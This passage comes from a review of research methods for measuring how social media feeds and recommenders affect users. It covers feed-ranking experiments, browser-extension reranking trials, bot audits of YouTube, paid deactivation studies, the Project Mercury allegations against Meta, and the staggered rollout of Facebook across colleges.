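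In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán makes a similar point about newcomers and adds that nobody knows whether the effect fades or grows after seven weeks. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the conservative shift is a by-product of the algorithm promoting whatever political content gets the most engagement. In his view, that content happened to be conservative in America in 2023, so the shift could go in a different direction in another country.

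### The premise that fails

The Meta results encouraged a simple inference. After they came out, the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with the political scientist Andy Guess, introduced them with the remark that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Three months without the ranked feed did not change people's attitudes.
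2. If years of ranking had changed their attitudes, three months without it would have changed them at least partly back.
3. So years of ranking had not changed their attitudes.

The second premise is that the effect reverses quickly. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that there is no general reason to believe this. They imagine a trial in which long-time users of the language app Duolingo are asked to stop using it for a week. The users would still speak the language at the end, but nobody would conclude that Duolingo can't teach languages. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

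A simple model shows how much a short experiment can miss. Suppose years of ranking have moved an attitude by E, and that after the ranking stops, half of the remaining effect disappears every h weeks. An experiment that removes the ranking for t weeks will then measure a difference of

E · (1 − 2^(−t/h)).

The table assumes that the accumulated effect is 0.30 SD, a figure chosen only for illustration.

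| Time for half the effect to fade | Difference after 7 weeks | Difference after 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.27 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 3 months | 0.09 SD | 0.15 SD |
| 1 year | 0.03 SD | 0.05 SD |
| 2 years | 0.01 SD | 0.02 SD |
| It never fades | 0 | 0 |

An experiment that can rule out effects of 0.12 SD would detect the top two cases after three months and miss the other three. A null result is therefore evidence against a large effect that fades quickly, but it can't distinguish a small effect from a large one that fades slowly.

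Removing a harmful product can make people worse off at first. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of smokers who quit for two weeks. They become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear. A trial that ended after those two weeks would suggest that smoking improves mood. If a feed is habit-forming, a trial that removes it for a few weeks could mislead in the same way.

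Any study that begins after years of exposure can show what happens when experienced users stop, but not what would have happened if they had never started. Randomising well doesn't remove this limitation, which also applies to a reverse test that takes autoplay away from people who already have the habit. To measure the full effect, a researcher needs people who haven't yet been exposed to the ranking, such as new users. Twitter's holdout from 2016 included some new accounts, so it is one of the few groups that could have provided this comparison.

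### What the null results do rule out

Bak-Coleman and colleagues regard persistence and interference as fundamental barriers to inferring causes from studies like the Meta experiments, whereas the project's researchers had listed them as limitations. They argue that attitudes in a society can't be calculated by adding up the effects on separate individuals, because people influence one another and the accounts they read. They propose combining experiments with observational data and models of how effects spread, and assigning whole networks of friends to the same feed where possible.

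The Meta researchers offer a different explanation for the lack of an effect. Political posts are a small part of what people see on Facebook, Facebook is a small part of the information they get, and persuasion is difficult, especially during a bitter presidential campaign. In their view, attitudes stayed the same because the feed had never influenced them much. Both explanations predict what the Meta studies found, so we can't tell from those studies alone which is right.

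Bak-Coleman and colleagues seem right about the history of polarisation but too dismissive about policy. The Meta experiment that moved existing users to chronological feeds is close to the right test of a law that would do the same. It suggests that the law would not change attitudes within three months, and that on Facebook it might expose people to more untrustworthy sources. Interference remains a problem, because a law would change everyone's feed at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend testing realistic changes to platforms and accept that some of the Meta studies did so.

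Researchers could also explain away any null result from removing an algorithm by saying that its effects persist, so this explanation needs independent evidence. The X experiment provides some for opinions about policy and current events, but only on one platform. None of these studies tested switching on a ranked feed for Facebook or Instagram users who had been without one.

The X experiment counts against the critics on affective polarisation. Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on the combined measure of partisanship and polarisation, and the confidence interval excludes effects larger than about 0.04 SD in either direction. Persistence can't explain this, since these people were gaining the ranked feed rather than losing it. Feeds can affect polarisation, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) showed in a 10-day experiment that reranked hostile political posts on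 X. The critics can still argue that seven weeks is too short for ordinary ranking to polarise anyone, or that ranking had already polarised both groups through the people around them. A trial that assigns new users, together with their friends, to different feeds for a year or more could test both possibilities.

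## Feeds changed or simulated by outside researchers

Gauthier and colleagues ran their X experiment without the company's help, but they could only compare the two feeds that X already offered. Outside researchers can test a ranking that no platform offers by changing volunteers' feeds in their browsers. In two such trials, the changed feeds slightly improved people's feelings about political opponents, and the larger trial found no effect on well-being. Researchers can also use automated accounts to record what a platform recommends, but these accounts don't show how people fare.

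### Rewriting a feed in the browser

When someone opens X on a computer, her browser requests posts from X's server and receives a ranked batch. A browser extension, a small program that she adds to the browser, can catch the batch before it appears on screen, much as an ad blocker catches advertisements. In a feed experiment, the rest takes a few seconds:

1. The extension sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server.
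2. Software on that server, often a language model, scores each post for qualities such as hostility or compassion.
3. The server moves posts up or down, removes some, or adds others that the researchers have collected.
4. The browser displays the new batch.

Researchers can change a feed this way without the platform agreeing to it or explaining how its ranking works. They send the control group's posts through the same route and return them unchanged. Otherwise the treated group's feed would be slower as well as different, and the delay alone might make people use it less.

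Researchers using browser extensions can only rearrange the posts the platform has already picked for a user or add others. The extensions also don't work in phone apps, where most social media use happens.

### Ten days with more or less hostility

Piccardi and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024. They used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the intervention.

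The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. Over the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one treated group and added hostile posts for the other. The added posts fitted the reader's own politics and came from other participants' feeds. People rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

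| Compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Emotions reported afterwards | No significant change | No significant change |

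Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts in warmth with three or more years of the long-run rise in American polarisation. But both confidence intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Removing nearly all the hostile posts changed warmth no more than adding about a quarter did, which suggests either that feelings don't respond in proportion to exposure or that chance distorted one of the estimates.

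The effects on anger and sadness appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the survey at the end. Warmth differed in the final survey, but people answered it the day after the experiment finished, so it can't show how long the difference lasted. Participants also had unusually high exposure to the changed feeds, because the team admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political and told them to use X every day, only in the browser.

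It is unclear whether a less hostile feed reduces activity on a platform. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. *Science* later published the study (Stanford University, 2025), and The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the less hostile feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

### Five ranking rules on three platforms

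*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which tested whether such changes work over months and on several platforms. The researchers wanted to find rankings that improve relations between political groups. They chose three ranking rules through a competition and added two of their own. Between September 2024 and February 2025, an extension either applied one of the five rules to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of 9,386 Americans or left their feeds unchanged.

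In the table, an asterisk marks effects that are significant at the 5% level. Negative numbers mean less polarisation and worse experiences.

| Rule | Change to the feed | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
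| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that break party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expects both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
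| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The polarisation index combines two gaps: how much more warmly people feel towards their own party's voters than towards the other party's, and how much more comfortable they are having friends in their own party than in the other. The gap in warmth fell by about 1.5 degrees from an average of 40, which is not significant at the 5% level on its own.

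This figure and the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, although Stray and colleagues call them similar. The 2.1 degrees are extra warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees are a narrowing of the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and the other, roughly half of which seems to come from people cooling towards their own side.

The evidence that polarisation fell is weaker than the evidence that people's experiences got worse. The team registered ten main outcomes in advance, so a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The published standard errors imply p-values of about 0.02 for polarisation and 0.002 for experiences. All five rules point towards less polarisation, which the project's lead finds encouraging in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing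 Engagement*, but they share one control group. If polarisation happened to rise in that group by chance, every rule would look helpful.

In the questions about experiences, participants reported whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that inserted posts may have displaced posts from accounts people valued. The project's lead adds that the rules never went through user testing.

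The team measured well-being with five standard questions about mood, energy and sleep, and found no significant change. The estimated effect was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03 SD. This interval excludes the 0.1 SD a year that would be hard for any one user to notice, at least for these changes over the months measured. But four of the rules targeted polarisation and the fifth targeted knowledge of the news, on which it had no significant effect, so the result is weak evidence about a feed designed to help people sleep or feel less lonely.

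The rise in use of X is small in minutes but not in proportion, since participants averaged about three minutes a day there on their computers. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and use of Reddit by 0.20. These combined figures are almost identical to those for the two Uprank rules alone, probably because the statistical model compares people only with others who reached the same day of the experiment on the same date. The control group's count of days began when those two rules started, so people under the other three rules seem to have had nobody to be compared with. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives changes in the same directions (+0.13 minutes for X, −0.29 for Facebook and −0.12 for Reddit), but the gain on X is less than half as large.

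### From 17,095 installations to 3,739 answers

Recruiting for a trial like this is hard. More than 250,000 people began the screening survey, which admitted only those who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and were included in the analysis, 5,700 answered a survey just before the election, and 3,739 answered the last one in January. Recruitment cost over $400,000, and the team thinks it nearly exhausted the participants that American survey firms could supply that quickly.

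The early losses can't have biased the comparison between groups, because people who removed the extension in the first week hadn't yet seen a new ranking. Everyone's feed stayed unchanged for at least 14 days after sign-up. The losses do make the sample less typical of social media users, and 62% of those who stayed leaned towards the Democrats. Later attrition could cause bias, but about 53% of both the treated and control groups answered at least one follow-up survey.

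The trial collected data for six months, but nobody had used a changed feed for that long when they answered a survey. The two Uprank rules started on 6 September. The other three started in early October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook. People who answered before the election had therefore used a changed feed for between one week and two months, and those who answered in January for about three to four months. The published estimates average the two surveys, and more people answered the first. An effect that was still growing in January would look smaller in that average than in the January survey alone.

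The treatment also reached only a small part of participants' social media use. They averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites with the extension running, while half reported spending more than 90 minutes a day on social media.

### Would a whole platform see more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, for three reasons. The ranking would cover phones as well as computers. People who become less polarised share less polarising material, which would improve their friends' feeds too. Creators, including journalists and politicians, would also start writing for the new ranking.

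The argument about phones is the easiest to quantify. If a participant did 40% of her scrolling on a computer, and the effect grew in proportion to the share of her feed that changed, changing her whole feed would raise the effect from 0.027 SD to about 0.07 SD. Nobody has tested whether the effect grows proportionally, and Piccardi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt it.

The other two effects could not occur in this trial, because the participants were scattered individuals whose friends and favourite creators still used the ordinary feeds. The thumbnail redesigns that Zheng and Zhao describe suggest that changes can work better once creators adapt. But creators might learn to phrase the same attacks in language that a classifier scores as compassionate. The decline in people's experiences could also spread through the same channels as the drop in polarisation, in which case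 some people would leave the platform or switch the ranking off.

The project's lead also calls the effects of a ranking change permanent and possibly compounding, but the trial is evidence only of a small average effect while the rules were running. The team removed the extension in February 2025 and has reported no survey taken since, so it is unknown how much of the effect remained.

### A feed built from scratch on Bluesky

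Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build complete feeds for its users, so researchers can test feeds there without altering a company's ranking. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* describes an experiment published in *Nature* in May 2026. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which the team calls "diversified extremity", lowered the ranking of accounts that post extremely often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

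Compared with the chronological feed, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The diversified feed contained less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more.

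The last result may differ from the worse experiences in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge because the comparison groups were different. Stray and colleagues compared their rules with the rankings that Facebook, X and Reddit actually use, which the companies have refined for years. Brady's team compared its feed with an engagement ranking it had built itself, which may have been easier to improve on. Bluesky's users also lean left, so they may react differently from people elsewhere.

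Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are building GreenEarth, a set of open-source tools for running feeds of this kind on Bluesky and related apps. GreenEarth could provide evidence from everyday use if researchers assign the feeds at random.

### Bots that copy a real viewer

Records of what people click can't show how much of that activity a recommender caused. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of an Amazon customer who is looking at winter gloves, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. She might have searched for a hat anyway. Simple counts of such clicks attribute 10% to 30% of a site's activity to recommenders, which is probably an overestimate.

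To separate the two on YouTube, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen records, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots logged in and watched the person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then continued with the person's next 60 videos. The others followed fixed rules: always take the top video in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated

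user's preference = partisanship of the videos the person watched − partisanship of the videos a rule-following bot watched.

Suppose a person's next 60 videos average 0.15 on a scale where zero is politically neutral, and a bot that always takes the top recommendation averages 0.06. The method attributes the difference of 0.09 to the person's own choices. In the real data, the gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a viewer's history. On average, people would have watched videos that were less partisan if they had followed YouTube's recommendations.

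A second experiment switched bots from far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, however many far-right videos the bots had watched before. A few remained on the homepage after 90 moderate videos, and the decline there was slower for bots with a longer far-right history.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommender was not pushing these viewers towards the far right in early 2023. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also conclude that viewing mostly reflects people's own preferences, but their method can't establish that. The recorded histories come from people who were using YouTube with its recommender switched on. If years of recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the formula would count that taste as her own preference. The method compares following the recommender blindly with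 using it selectively, so it can't show what she would have watched if the recommender had never existed.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and nobody can rerun the experiment on the earlier version. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the data exclude phones. The researchers also gave every video its channel's average political score.

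A bot can record that a feed contains more hostile posts or more videos about dieting, but it can't show how they affect a person's mood or sleep. It also doesn't reproduce how people get bored, change their minds or delete the app. To estimate harm from exposure, a researcher needs a separate trial that measures how a given amount of exposure affects people. Even then the estimate is uncertain, because unequal doses can have similar effects, as they did in Piccardi and colleagues' experiments.

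Bots are better suited to detecting drift in the system. An auditor could replay the same 125 viewing histories every month and record what the platform recommends. Because the simulated viewers never change, any trend must come from the recommender or the videos available to it. Auditors can also give bots viewing histories that would be unethical to impose on a person, such as weeks of videos about self-harm.

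### Users who exist only in software

Researchers with access to the recommender itself don't need the live platform. In the Google study *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2020), Yao, Halpern and colleagues ask how to tell whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating or merely reflects what people like. In their simulation, the recommender offers a list of items, an artificial user picks one and rates it, and the recommender uses the choice and rating to draw up the next list.

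Some of these users have no tastes at all and always take the first item, or pick at random. If their diet still gets worse over time, the recommender must be responsible. Others have a preference of fixed strength α for some property ρ, and choose item v with probability

P(v) = exp(α · ρ(v)) / Σ exp(α · ρ(u)),

where the sum covers every item u on the list. Say that ρ is 1 for desserts and 0 for everything else, and that two of ten dishes on the list are desserts. A user with α = 0 picks a dessert 20% of the time, one with α = 1 about 40%, and one with α = 2 about 65%. The researcher can then run thousands of steps for each α and see whether the recommender offers more and more desserts to the users who are most susceptible.

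Yao and colleagues deliberately keep their simulated users simple, because realistic ones are at least as hard to build as a good recommender. They want to find out what a system could do to an unusual person, such as someone who skips meals for dessert, even if such people are too rare to affect any average. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots start with the habits of real viewers, so their results describe people who exist, but each run on the live site takes days. Simulations are much faster, but companies don't share their recommenders, so outsiders can rarely run simulations on a commercial system.

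Researchers can give simulated users changing tastes or moods, as Carroll and colleagues did in a study that penalised a recommender for shifting preferences. The results then depend on the rule for how users change. If a researcher assumes that each sad video lowers a user's mood by 0.01 SD and that the loss never fades, 100 videos will lower it by 1 SD. If half of each loss fades overnight and the user watches one video a day, their mood will never be more than 0.02 SD below normal. Researchers can only find out which assumption is closer to the truth by measuring real people over time.

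## Studies that take the product away

Researchers can test how a product affects people by paying some users to stop using it. In the largest experiment of this kind, people who gave up Facebook for six weeks in 2020 felt slightly better than people who gave it up for one week. Another study looked at the reverse change, Facebook's spread across American colleges in 2004 and 2005, and found that students' mental health got slightly worse where it arrived. Neither study can show whether a ranking algorithm was responsible.

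### How a deactivation experiment works

A deactivation experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers ask users how much money they would want for giving up the product, and admit those who name a price the study can afford.
2. After a first survey, the researchers randomly choose who gets paid to stay away.
3. They check, ideally in the company's own logs, who actually stays away.
4. They survey both groups at the end, including the people who went back early.

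Before randomly assigning participants to groups, researchers have to ask all of them how much they would need to be paid to quit the product. If researchers asked only the people assigned to quit, those most attached to the product would refuse and drop out, while similar people would remain in the group that kept it.

The difference between the group that quits and the group that doesn't is the effect of the whole product compared with whatever people do instead. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because someone who deactivates Facebook also loses her friends' photos, her groups, the ads and the notifications. If ranking lowers her mood by 0.10 SD and news from friends raises it by 0.04 SD, quitting will improve it by 0.06 SD. Quitting would have the same effect if the ranking were harmless and notifications lowered her mood by 0.10 SD instead. To separate the two, a researcher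 could add a third group that keeps the product but gets a chronological feed.

### Two trials before American elections

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomised 2,897 people and paid some of them to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who quit reported higher well-being and became less polarised, but they also knew less about the news. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than the control group and valued it less. The price people demand before they quit may therefore overstate what the product is worth to them, which is another reason to be cautious about the $31 a month that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found.

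A much larger trial followed in 2020, as part of the same Meta project that tested chronological feeds. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report it in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. Several authors worked at Meta. Participants used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week.

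At the end, both groups reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. The control group had been back on the platform for at least five weeks by then, so its short break fell outside those four weeks.

On a typical day during the other five weeks, 15% to 20% of the people paid to stay away used the platform anyway, compared with about 90% of the control group. To estimate the effect of staying away completely, the researchers took the difference between the groups as assigned (the intention-to-treat effect) and divided it by a measure of how much the payment had reduced use. For Facebook that measure was 0.871, so an intention-to-treat effect of about 0.052 SD becomes 0.060 SD. Positive numbers for mood in the table mean people felt better.

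| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Emotional state, all three questions | +0.060 SD | +0.041 SD |
| 95% confidence interval (approximate) | 0.03 to 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Happiness | +0.064 SD | +0.044 SD |
| Less depression | +0.039 SD | +0.026 SD |
| Less anxiety | +0.028 SD | +0.024 SD |
| Time on the platform's app | −37 minutes a day | −20 minutes a day |
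| Time on all phone apps | −9 minutes a day | No significant change |

These effects are small. Quitting Facebook would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. By comparison, psychological interventions such as mindfulness training improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD. The Instagram result is also no longer statistically significant once the researchers correct for the 61 outcomes they examined across the project.

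The Facebook effect was larger in people aged 35 and over than in younger people. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD, while the estimates for younger men and for older men and women were less than half that size and not significant. The researchers had not preregistered these comparisons, and the differences among the four Instagram groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). The finding about young women needs a trial designed to test it. It also doesn't cover teenagers under 18, the group people worry about most.

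About a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phones. They spent three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The average effect of quitting Instagram therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsers. If those apps were equally bad for people, quitting Instagram would have no effect on mood, however harmful Instagram was.

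The timing is another limitation, because the control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than before it or in December. Quitting may therefore have spared people more stress than it usually would. But it did not help politically active people significantly more than others, which suggests that avoiding election news wasn't the main cause of the improvement.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. Of those who joined, about 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram dropped out, and people paid for the long break were about two percentage points more likely to finish. Even under worst-case assumptions about those who dropped out, the Facebook effect on emotional state stays above zero.

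Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if there had been no experiment, by comparing heavier and lighter users and following the same people over time. These estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### Project Mercury

In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on another deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury. The public learned of it in November 2025 from a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms. According to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025), the filing quotes internal documents saying that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. Dawn describes a study of Facebook and Instagram, while The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*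 (2025) mentions only Facebook. Dawn's article doesn't give a sample size or effect size, or say whether Meta assigned people at random.

The school districts' lawyers allege that Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings internally as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. They say staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid, and that one employee compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct. They also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

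Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. In a post that LegalReader quotes, he said Mercury was a pilot designed to overcome expectation effects, in which people report feeling better after quitting because they believe that quitting is good for them, but that it did not overcome them.

Whether Meta hid the result is a separate question from whether the result was valid, and on validity Mercury adds little to what outside researchers have published. Allcott and colleagues list seven earlier trials of breaks lasting at least a week, and all seven estimates point towards better well-being, though not all are statistically significant. The 2025 paper, which Meta staff helped write, points the same way. Outsiders can't use Mercury to judge how large the harm is without knowing the number of participants and the size of the effects.

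Later court proceedings have not settled the argument about Mercury's method. In a related case brought by several states, a federal judge mostly refused to decide the claims without a trial (Law360, *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). During a trial over claims that Meta hid harms to young people, a judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*), but a settlement doesn't determine whether a study was sound. In newly unredacted documents, Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health (Law360, *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*). The documents are relevant to Meta's willingness to do such research, but not to what the pilot found.

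Under the settlement, Meta is to block notifications during the school day and set daily time limits, among other changes. *3 things districts need to know* (Arundel, 2026) describes the states' praise for these changes. If Meta introduces them in some places before others, researchers could compare those places without recruiting or paying participants.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

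Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted one group of colleges after another, until it let in the general public in September 2006. Students needed a college email address to join, and by September 2005 about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile. This staggered rollout created a natural experiment that is the opposite of a deactivation trial, because people who had never had the product gained it, along with nearly everyone around them.

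*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. The scores below are invented, and higher scores mean worse mental health.

| Average score | Spring 2004 | Spring 2005 | Spring 2006 |
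|---|---|---|---|
| College A (Facebook from autumn 2004) | 20 | 24 | 29 |
| College B (Facebook from autumn 2005) | 16 | 18 | 22 |

In spring 2005, only College A has Facebook. Its score is 6 points worse than College B's, but it was already 4 points worse the year before. Its score has risen by 4 points, but College B's rose by 2 without Facebook. The estimate is

(24 − 20) − (18 − 16) = 2 points.

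The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that College A's score would also have risen by 2 if Facebook had never arrived. If the score would have risen by 4 anyway, the true effect is zero.

A second problem appears in 2006, when College B gets Facebook and an analyst uses College A as the comparison. College B's score rises by 4 and College A's by 5, so Facebook seems to have improved mental health at College B by 1 point. In these invented figures, it actually did 2 points of harm there. The estimate is wrong because the harm at College A was still growing, from 2 points in the first year to 5 in the second. A simple analysis of staggered arrival can therefore fail when harm builds slowly. Braghieri and colleagues repeated their analysis with four newer methods that avoid comparing new arrivals with colleges that already had Facebook. All four showed effects that increased over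 time.

In the paper's main analysis, Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15. By the paper's calculation, this is equivalent to a two-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%, and to about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. Symptoms of depression and anxiety accounted for most of the effect, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

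Facebook reached more selective colleges earlier, and their students already had worse mental health. Comparing changes in mental health across colleges removes that gap, as long as it would have stayed the same size without Facebook. Before Facebook arrived, scores at the earlier and later colleges moved in much the same way. Allowing each group of colleges its own linear trend lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.077 SD.

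The researchers also compared students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, a Harvard senior had had access to Facebook for more than three semesters and a first-year student for only one. Students with longer access were worse off, even though both groups had lived through the same events on campus. Five semesters of access raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by around 32%. Slow harm would be expected to produce this pattern, and a trial lasting a few weeks couldn't have found it.

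Two findings suggest that Facebook did not merely make students more willing to admit to problems. After it arrived, they were no more likely to answer the survey's questions on mental health, and their reports of other stigmatised experiences, such as sexual assault, did not change. Another cause could still explain the result if it reached the same colleges in the same academic terms as Facebook, though it is hard to think of one.

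The study is weaker evidence about recommender systems because Facebook had no news feed during the rollout, so a ranking algorithm can hardly have caused the effect. Braghieri and colleagues think the effect came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, who had more reason to feel left out.

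### If recovery is slow

As with switching off a ranked feed, how much harm a trial detects depends on how fast the harm fades. If half of the remaining harm fades every two weeks after someone quits, a survey about the last four weeks of a six-week break would detect about 73% of the total, and the 0.060 SD result for Facebook would imply a total harm of about 0.08 SD. If half fades every three months, the survey would detect only 19%, and the same result would imply about 0.3 SD.

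The earlier trials provide some evidence against slow recovery. If recovery were slow, longer breaks should show larger benefits, but these trials lasted only one to four weeks and their weighted average effect was 0.11 SD, larger than in the longer 2020 trial. However, the earlier trials were small, most had no preregistered analysis plan, and their participants and survey questions differed. A better test would randomly assign people to breaks of one, three and six months and survey them all throughout.

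### People who know they have quit

People in a deactivation trial know they have stopped using Facebook, so their answers may reflect a belief that the break ought to have helped. In the 2020 trial, the average effect on the three questions across both platforms was about the same as 3.8% of people answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how often they felt happy. That belief alone could easily produce a change of this size. Meta's objection to Mercury is therefore reasonable, but it applies to every deactivation trial, including the one Meta staff helped write.

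Allcott and colleagues reduced the influence of participants' expectations on their answers by giving both groups a break and by asking about mood in a long survey that was mostly about politics. They couldn't remove it, because one group still knew it had given up the platform for six weeks and was earning $125 more for doing so. The large effect for young women on Instagram could reflect real harm, but it could also reflect expectations, because people had been warning for years that social media was bad for young women.

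This objection mostly doesn't apply to the college study. The students weren't in an experiment, nobody paid them, and the health survey had no questions about social media. If expectations explained all the benefits of quitting, it would be odd to find harm of a similar size among people who had no reason to expect any.

Researchers running a new trial could ask people beforehand how they expect a break to make them feel. If those who expect no benefit improve as much as the rest, expectations aren't the explanation. If they improve less, the result is harder to interpret, since people may expect to feel better because they have noticed that the product makes them feel bad. Measuring outcomes that depend less on opinion, such as sleep recorded by a wearable device, would help more.

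### Quitting alone

The prices that students put on a campus without TikTok suggest that a trial in which scattered individuals quit could understate the benefit of everyone quitting. Such a trial could also overstate that benefit if much of the participants' improvement comes from feeling that they have escaped something their friends haven't.

The college rollout study measures the effect on everyone at once, including the few students who never joined. The rollout's effect on severe depression was 0.07 SD, close to the 0.09 SD improvement in feelings of depression when individuals quit in 2018. Braghieri and colleagues note that this similarity would fit a harm that comes mainly from a person's own use, but they warn against relying on the comparison because the studies differ in period, population and method.

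Someone deciding whether to delete her account needs an estimate of the effect of quitting alone, but a school or government considering a ban needs an estimate of the effect of everyone quitting together. It could get that estimate by randomising whole schools, or by studying events that take a product away from all its users at once, such as an outage or a chatbot's retirement.

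## Panel surveys and long-running cohorts

Deactivation trials last weeks, but researchers who only ask questions can follow the same people for years. In a panel survey, they question the same people at regular intervals. A cohort study is a panel of people with a common starting point, such as a school year. These studies show whether someone's use rises before or after their loneliness does, though not whether one caused the other. Two large recent cohort studies have produced conflicting results on whether heavier social media use predicts worse mental health in adolescents a year later. Any average effect looks small.

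### Averages and deviations

If heavy users are lonelier than light users in a single survey, they may have been lonelier all along. With a panel, a researcher can split each answer into two parts. Write x for a person's daily hours of use in year t and x̄ for her own average over all the years:

x = x̄ + (x − x̄).

We can split loneliness in the same way. The between-person association shows whether people who use the product more on average are also lonelier on average, while the within-person association shows whether someone is lonelier than usual when she uses it more than usual. The two associations differ in these invented figures.

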